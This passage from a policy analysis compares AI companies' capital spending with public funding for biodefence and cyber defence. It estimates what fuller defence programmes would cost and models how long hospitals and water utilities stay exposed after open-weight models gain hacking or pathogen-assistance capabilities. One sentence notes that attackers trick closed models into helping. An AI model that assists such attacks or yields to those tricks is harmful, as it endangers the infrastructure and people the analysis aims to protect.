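| BARDA | Developing vaccines, drugs and tests | $1,015 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Storing medicines and equipment | $980 million |
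| Project BioShield | Buying treatments that have no commercial market | $825 million |
| Public health emergency grants | State and local health departments | $735 million |
| Hospital preparedness | Hospitals and regional planning | $305 million |
| Total | | $3,860 million |

This total leaves out military biodefence and most laboratory research. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases has about $6.6 billion a year, but much of that goes to HIV, asthma and other illnesses that are not bioweapon threats. Smaller sums appear in less obvious places, such as the House's Homeland Security bill for 2027, which contains $50 million for research on detecting biological threats.

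Emergency spending can far exceed these amounts. Operation Warp Speed committed more than $18 billion to Covid vaccines and treatments in 2020, which is about 18 years of BARDA's regular budget. That money was spent after the virus had arrived, so adding it to an ordinary year's total would make American biodefence look better funded than it usually is. An agency may also have money but choose not to spend it on a particular defence. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to design for a new virus.

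### Britain and the European Union

British figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different things. The government's 2023 biological security strategy puts spending at about £1.5 billion a year, but this includes protecting farm animals and crops. In its 2022 cyber strategy, the government planned to spend £2.6 billion over three years on cyber security and replacing old government computers. Per person per year, that is about twice CISA's budget, though the United States pays to replace its old computers from other budgets.

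The European Union's totals look small because national governments pay for most health care and policing. HERA, the Union's health emergency authority, planned to spend about €1 billion a year, and the Digital Europe fund originally set aside about €1.6 billion for cyber security over seven years. A fair European total would require adding up 27 national budgets, each with its own definition of preparedness.

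### Three ratios

Amazon spent about $131 billion on capital equipment in 2025, Microsoft $118 billion, Alphabet $91 billion and Meta $72 billion. The companies count leased equipment differently, and some of the money went on warehouses and ordinary cloud storage, so the total of about $410 billion is an upper estimate of what these four spent on AI. In February 2026, their planned spending for the year came to about $650 billion, using analysts' estimates for Microsoft.

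Governments also pay for AI research. The United States spends roughly $3 billion a year on non-military AI research, a little more than it spends on CISA.

Dividing the companies' 2025 spending by public spending on defence gives very different answers for different meanings of "defence".

| What counts as defence | Public money | Company spending per dollar of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Three schemes prompted by AI | $47.5 million | About $8,600 |
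| CISA and the five biological programmes | $6.7 billion | About $61 |
| All civilian cyber security, the five programmes and infectious disease research | $23.4 billion | About $18 |

The top row adds the $29.5 million in prizes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge to the two British grant schemes, worth up to £13.5 million, or about $18 million. It counts several years of money as one year's spending, which overstates defence spending, but it also omits smaller schemes. A complete list might be several times longer, and the ratio would still be in the thousands. The bottom row also overstates defence spending, because it uses a presidential budget request for cyber security and includes all funding for asthma research.

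An advocate can therefore choose any figure from $18 to $8,600 without misstating a budget. The middle row is the most informative because most of its money would help against an AI-assisted attack, even though Congress created the programmes for other reasons. It created Project BioShield in 2004, for example, after someone sent anthrax to politicians and journalists.

On the middle definition, the ratio rises to about 101 in 2026, assuming biological budgets are unchanged. CISA's smaller budget explains very little of that rise, since the ratio would still have been about 97 if Congress had kept the agency at its 2025 level. The ratio is therefore a poor way to track government action on defence, because it barely changes when the main civilian cyber agency loses a tenth of its budget.

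### Money set aside for AI resilience

Bengio and colleagues looked for funds meant specifically to help society withstand AI and found that the known sums "remain small relative to overall AI investment". For comparison, they cite $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

Several of the funds on their list may support good causes but have little to do with defence against attack. OpenAI committed $50 million to AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, and Anthropic announced $10 million for research on AI's economic effects. A $2 million fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI for work such as watermarking and public education is more closely related to defence. Anthropic has promised much larger sums to cyber defenders, but mostly as credits for using its own models.

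Philanthropists have paid for biodefence for longer. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded pandemic preparedness for about a decade, and Sentinel Bio supports work on DNA screening. Foundations and governments both fund CEPI, the vaccine coalition, which sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 plan.

By far the largest pledge came from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "technical solutions to AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money between them or when it would pay. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion (4% of the pledge) over the following year across several causes, including resilience.

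If half the pledge went to resilience over ten years, it would provide $1.25 billion a year, more than BARDA's budget. Adding that amount to the top row of the table would cut the ratio from about 8,600 to about 316. So one donor's decisions about timing could do more for AI-specific defence than any government has done so far. If the foundation instead spent nearly all of the pledge on medical research, the ratio would barely change.

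The foundation's wealth consists mostly of shares in OpenAI, which were worth about $130 billion when it made the pledge. If a disaster led investors to lose confidence in AI companies or governments to restrict them, the shares would lose value and the foundation would have less to spend on defence. Because it controls OpenAI, the foundation may also be slow to fund research showing that the company's products are dangerous. These problems don't justify refusing the money, but they are reasons for governments not to treat it as a replacement for their own funding.

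### What the ratios leave out

Capital spending is a bad measure of danger. If chips became half as expensive, companies could train the same models for less and the ratio would fall, but the models would be just as useful to an attacker. A laboratory that releases a dangerous model trained on a small budget hardly affects the ratio. Much of the $650 billion will pay for answering office workers' questions, and building a second data centre to serve twice as many of them doesn't double anyone's ability to make a virus.

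The ratios also exclude private spending on security. The research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $213 billion on information security in 2025, more than half of what the four companies spent on capital equipment. Society as a whole therefore spends less than sixty times as much on AI as on defence. Private buyers mostly protect themselves, though, so the case for public money still holds.

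Much of the money in existing defence budgets is for natural outbreaks and ordinary crime, and legislators set the amounts for an earlier level of risk. If AI makes attacks more common, $3.9 billion that was barely enough in 2019 may be too little now, and counting it in full would hide the shortfall.

Bengio and colleagues describe a "funding gap" between spending on resilience and the potential scale of the risks. Nobody has measured that scale well enough to base a budget on it. It is more practical to decide which defences are needed, estimate the cost of each and compare the total with what governments already spend.

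### What a serious programme would cost

Several estimates of the cost of biodefence have been published, all before there was much concern about chatbots. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group led by former American officials, proposed an "Apollo Program" costing about $10 billion a year for a decade. It would develop vaccines for each major family of viruses, cheap home tests and better protective equipment. The White House published its own plan that September, costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year. More than half was for vaccines and treatments.

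The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that pandemic preparedness worldwide needs about $31 billion a year. They thought poorer countries would need about $10.5 billion a year more in international aid than they were getting. That shortfall matters to rich countries too, because an outbreak that a poor country misses can reach them by air the next day.

The United States is about $6 billion a year short of the Apollo figure if all $3.9 billion for existing programmes counts towards it, and $10 billion short if none does.

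No comparable estimate exists for protecting hospitals, utilities and shared software from AI-assisted attacks, but the cost of one part, testing, can be estimated from CISA's request. The agency expected to save $19.3 million by cutting as many as 240 tests, or about $80,000 per test. The United States has about 6,100 hospitals. Testing each of them once would cost about $490 million, or $163 million a year if each were tested every three years. CISA appears to run about 400 tests a year across all kinds of infrastructure, and the cut would leave about 160.

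Adding repairs would bring the first year's cost to about $570 million. The repairs include shared engineers for water systems, at the $375 million a year estimated earlier, and a one-off $34 million for maintainers to clear the backlog of software flaws. This is still far from a full programme because it excludes replacing equipment that nobody can patch. The $3.7 billion that schools and libraries requested from the US communications regulator gives a better sense of the full cost.

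The Apollo programme and these modest cyber measures would together have a funding gap of about $7 billion to $11 billion a year. That is between 1% and 2% of what the four companies planned to spend on capital equipment in 2026, and less than 0.2% of the US federal budget. The comparison with AI investment shows only that a country able to build the data centres can afford the defences.

In March 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, most of it for vaccines, treatments and early warning. Congress did not provide the money, even though it had a costed plan and US Covid deaths reached one million within about two months of the request.

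## Can defence be deployed before dangerous capabilities spread?

Even if Congress had approved the $88 billion, agencies would have needed years to turn it into vaccines, factories and equipment. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. The exposure window, W = max(0, T − B), is the time between month B, when a capability becomes widely available, and month T, when the defence is in place. In computer security, researchers have measured something close to B, and it is only a few months. T usually comes much later, and most of the time before it is spent on deciding and paying.

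### How far behind are open models?

The most detailed measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

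That gives a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

Estimates of the lag across many kinds of task are mostly a little shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average of four months since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says this gap had widened slightly since the previous October, while AISI's cyber gap narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other people's data. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) objects that a single number does not show which skills the open models have caught up on.

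All these figures measure past lags. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index 3.4 months after a closed model did. The best closed model had reached 60 by then, and the 3.4-month lag did not show how long open developers would need to match it. AISI likewise warned that its results did not predict when open models would repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos made in April 2026. But Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, expected open models to catch up with Mythos's cyber capabilities "in a matter of months", MLex reported. A lag of four to seven months would put that between August and November.

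The lag can also change. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023. A government that planned on the seven-month average could be wrong by several months in either direction.

### Falling prices

Once a capability exists, falling prices put it within reach of more people. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from AI falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million in computing today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. The cost falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, slowing to about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

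Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for hacking could differ. AISI's prices suggest it is fast for hacking too. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the closed model it matched cost $12.50. Defenders benefit from the same prices. A hospital's software supplier can scan its code far more often for the same money, but it still has to get the hospital to install the fixes.

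### Test scores and real attacks

A real attacker may need longer than the lag on benchmarks suggests. AISI's simulated networks have no security staff to fight back and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Open models also did worse on the long attack than on short tasks, and real break-ins are usually more like the long attack. Criminals also need time to build the model into their operations.

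There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag. AISI did not tune the open models for hacking, which a serious attacker might do. Some attackers trick closed models into helping, so they don't have to wait for an open one. Many don't need the best model. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports growing worry about cheaper models. Hakmeh (2026), in *Europe faces faster cyberattacks than ever*, writes that most attacks still exploit old and familiar weaknesses.

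The evidence from actual attacks is hard to interpret. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 reported attacks with known or suspected use of AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Attacks in which AI carried out part of the work, rather than only assisting a person, rose from 13 to 79. But these are counts of published reports, and journalists and security firms were looking harder in 2026. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults affected. That poll would miss an attack on a water company if its customers never heard about it.

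Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable planning figure for cyber defence, provided nobody treats it as a guaranteed period of safety.

### How long defence takes

The time it takes to deploy a defence can be divided into four steps: deciding on it, paying for it, building it and getting people to use it.

American agencies start drafting a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. They started on the 2027 budget roughly a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Congress still hadn't settled it two months into the fiscal year. Emergency funding is faster but can still take months. In February 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a virus that causes birth defects. Congress provided $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season.

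The table splits up four other cases. The steps sometimes overlapped.

| Case | Decide | Pay | Build | Adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair for the Log4j flaw, 2021 | No public decision needed | No public money needed | About 2 weeks | Perhaps a decade for the slowest users |
| US cyber security grants to states | 14 months from first House vote to law | 10 months more to invite applications | Varies by project | $172 million out of $1 billion awarded 33 months after the law |
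| US rule on screening DNA orders | 18 months | Enforcement money still short | Suppliers get certified during the phase-in | 11 months |
| Pfizer's Covid vaccine in Britain | 3 months to set up a taskforce | 3 months more to sign a contract | Under 11 months from genome to authorisation | 7 months to offer every adult a first dose |

The Log4j repair shows that a fix can take far longer to install everywhere than to write. Volunteers wrote it in a fortnight, but a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer. More typical flaws are also slow to repair. In its 2024 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch came out to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to use. Attackers typically began exploiting such flaws on a large scale within about five days. Exploited flaws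 have since become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

The vaccine was much faster than the two American schemes because the British government began later steps before earlier ones had finished. It ordered 30 million doses in July 2020, more than four months before anyone knew whether regulators would approve them.

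Factories take longer to set up. Moderna and the British government signed a final agreement in December 2022 for a plant that could make vaccines in a pandemic. It opened 33 months later, in September 2025. BioNTech needed about six months in 2020 and 2021 to buy a working factory in Marburg, Germany, convert it to make its Covid vaccine and get European approval. The Marburg plant came with trained staff, which is a good argument for paying to keep factories open between pandemics.

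### Two worked cases

Suppose month 0 is when a company releases the first closed model with a dangerous capability.

In the cyber case, a small water company can't afford to repair its systems and depends on a new public grant scheme. An open model with the same capability arrives after 4 to 7 months. In the biological case, the capability is helping a novice to make a pathogen, and the defence is a stock of reusable respirators for essential workers. An open model arrives after 4 to 8 months, but the attacker needs another 6 to 24 months to get materials and learn laboratory skills. The 6 to 24 months and the times for each step of the defence are guesses informed by the cases above.

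| Months | Water company | Respirators |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | 6–18 | 6–18 |
| Pay | 7–21 | 4–12 |
| Build | 1–6 | 6–18 |
| Adopt | 2–12 | 2–6 |
| Defence ready (T) | 16–57 | 18–54 |
| Capability usable by attackers (B) | 4–7 | 10–32 |
| Exposure window (W) | 9–53 | 0–44 |

Using the midpoint of every range, the water company is exposed for 31 months and the essential workers for 15. Even if every step goes well, the water company is exposed for nine months. The respirators could arrive in time, mainly because the attacker also faces biological delays.

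Deciding and paying take up at least two-thirds of the water company's time and more than half of the time for the respirators, where manufacturing takes another third. For a new vaccine factory, construction could easily be the longest step.

Some defenders are faster. Mozilla could plausibly repair Firefox and update most of its users within the four months, leaving no exposure window. The water company's problem returns with every new model, so a single round of grants would leave it exposed again a few years later.

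### How much time can controls add?

Controls on AI can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models how long that delay lasts. In the model, each potential user weighs what an AI capability is worth against what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more people find it worth acquiring, including people the government wants to keep it from. The controls then weaken even if the policy stays the same, because the government has to watch more and more of these people and may eventually be unable to keep up.

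Export controls and rules on renting computing power raise the cost, which deters the people who were only just willing to pay. A simple calculation shows how long that might last. If a control multiplies the cost by k, and the cost falls r-fold a year, the price is back where it started after

12 × ln k / ln r

months. The table uses the three rates from Roodman and Bye. They measured the cost of running AI, and the cost of acquiring a capability may fall at a different speed, so this is only an illustration.

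| Control multiplies the cost by | Cost falls 4.7-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 36 months | 22 months | 13 months |

At the middle rate, each tenfold increase in a control's severity adds 11 months. The calculation assumes that nobody publishes the weights. Once somebody does, users pay only to run the model.

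Sytsma concludes that controls provide a limited period before dangerous capabilities spread, which governments can extend by choosing enforcement methods whose cost rises little as the number of people to watch grows. Sytsma recommends using that time to build defences, especially controls on the other things an attacker needs, because these may stay scarce after the AI has become common. Synthetic DNA is an example in biology. Computer security has no good equivalent, unless one counts the unrepaired flaws that attackers exploit.

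A short delay would therefore help only a little. Six extra months would cut the water company's exposure from 31 months to 25. To close the window by delay alone, a government would need 31 months, which at the middle rate requires a control that raises the cost about 750-fold, so shortening T is more realistic.

### Ways to shorten the defence

Congress could create a standing fund by approving the money in advance and letting an agency release it when a closed model passes a particular test. Suppose officials have also chosen the recipients and negotiated the contracts, so that deciding and paying take one to three months. In the middle case, the water company's exposure then falls from 31 months to 7, and the essential workers' from 15 to zero. A six-month delay would then leave the water company exposed for one month, so the delay is much more useful with the fund than without it.

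Reserve funds have worked when they were funded in advance. During the Zika outbreak, a US public health emergency fund contained about $57,000. Congress created a larger reserve in 2018, and in early 2020 the health department drew $105 million from it for Covid, weeks before Congress passed its first emergency spending law for the pandemic.

The trigger is harder to get right. In 2017 the World Bank launched a scheme that would pay poor countries automatically during a pandemic. More than 2,200 people died of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the insurance part of the scheme paid nothing because its terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. It paid about $196 million for Covid, but only in late April 2020, when the virus had already spread nearly everywhere.

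*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that models master even the hardest AI tests soon after release, and that governments and companies may keep results to themselves. A fund triggered by one test could therefore pay out too early or never. AISI's 32-step attack would have been a decent trigger in 2026, since Mythos completed it while GLM-5.2 typically stalled at about step 11. The next trigger would need a harder test and a fixed date for releasing the money whatever the results.

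Open-source advocates might well accept this use of testing, because a bad result would trigger funding for hospitals without stopping anyone from publishing a model. Amodei and other restrictionists want models tested before release.

A government can make an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a product before it exists, so that companies build factories sooner. In 2007 donors pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Poor countries began receiving a new version in late 2010, the same year it went on sale in the United States. They had often waited a decade or more for earlier vaccines. Companies had already developed most of the science by 2007, so this is better evidence about speeding up supply than invention.

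Buying a defence early isn't enough if a later step delays its use. The United States had paid for a smallpox vaccine that also works against mpox. When mpox arrived in May 2022, nearly 800,000 finished doses were unavailable until late July, when regulators approved the Danish plant that had filled the vials.

**Prizes** attract new ideas, but funders can't be sure when someone will win. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took two years, as planned, but Britain's Longitude Prize for a quick test to guide antibiotic use opened in 2014 and had no winner until 2024. Prizes also don't get the winning tool installed, so they are best suited to development, which is already the shortest step in the cyber case.

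**Early access.** Project Glasswing's members started using Mythos in April 2026. AISI did not estimate how long open models would take to match Mythos, but if the lag were similar to those AISI had measured for earlier models, members would have had four to seven months. That would be enough time for organisations that could repair their own software, but not for the water company.

A public funder can start work on defences against unknown threats long before month 0, because they don't depend on knowing which capability comes next. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) treats resilience as a hedge against uncertainty about how much damage AI accidents and attacks will do. For the water company, these defences include offline backups and separated networks. Several of the experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson 2026) think established security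 controls can manage the threat from AI agents. Starting a year earlier shortens the exposure as much as delaying the capability by a year, and it requires no agreement with AI companies or China.

### Will AI speed up defence?

Optimists can reply that these times come from a world without capable AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) supports this reply by arguing that cheaper computing lets small groups reach existing capabilities but also lets the biggest companies reach new ones, so the leaders tend to stay ahead and can use their better models to protect everyone else. The paper adds that in biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that better models don't help enough.

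Besides finding flaws and writing patches, an AI agent might test a patch overnight on a virtual copy of a pumping station, or fill in the grant application. But even if AI made the building step instant for the water company and halved the time to install the repairs, the company would still be exposed for 24 months in the middle case, because most of the delay comes before anyone starts work.

Some of the delay is deliberate, because people need time to object to a proposed rule and legislators should be able to debate a budget. AI can speed up drafting, but it can't force a committee to vote.

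Other steps depend on human bodies and physical materials. Pfizer's Covid trial gave people two doses three weeks apart, and American regulators then wanted a median of two months of follow-up to look for side effects. An AI that designed a perfect vaccine in a day would not have shortened either wait, though regulators could choose to accept less evidence in a severe enough emergency. Factories need equipment that other factories have to make, and a nurse has to try on a respirator to find out whether it leaks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical work in research and development will advance proportionally less than digital work by the end of the decade. It also forecasts strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks, so vaccine factories may well be built faster in 2030 than they are now.
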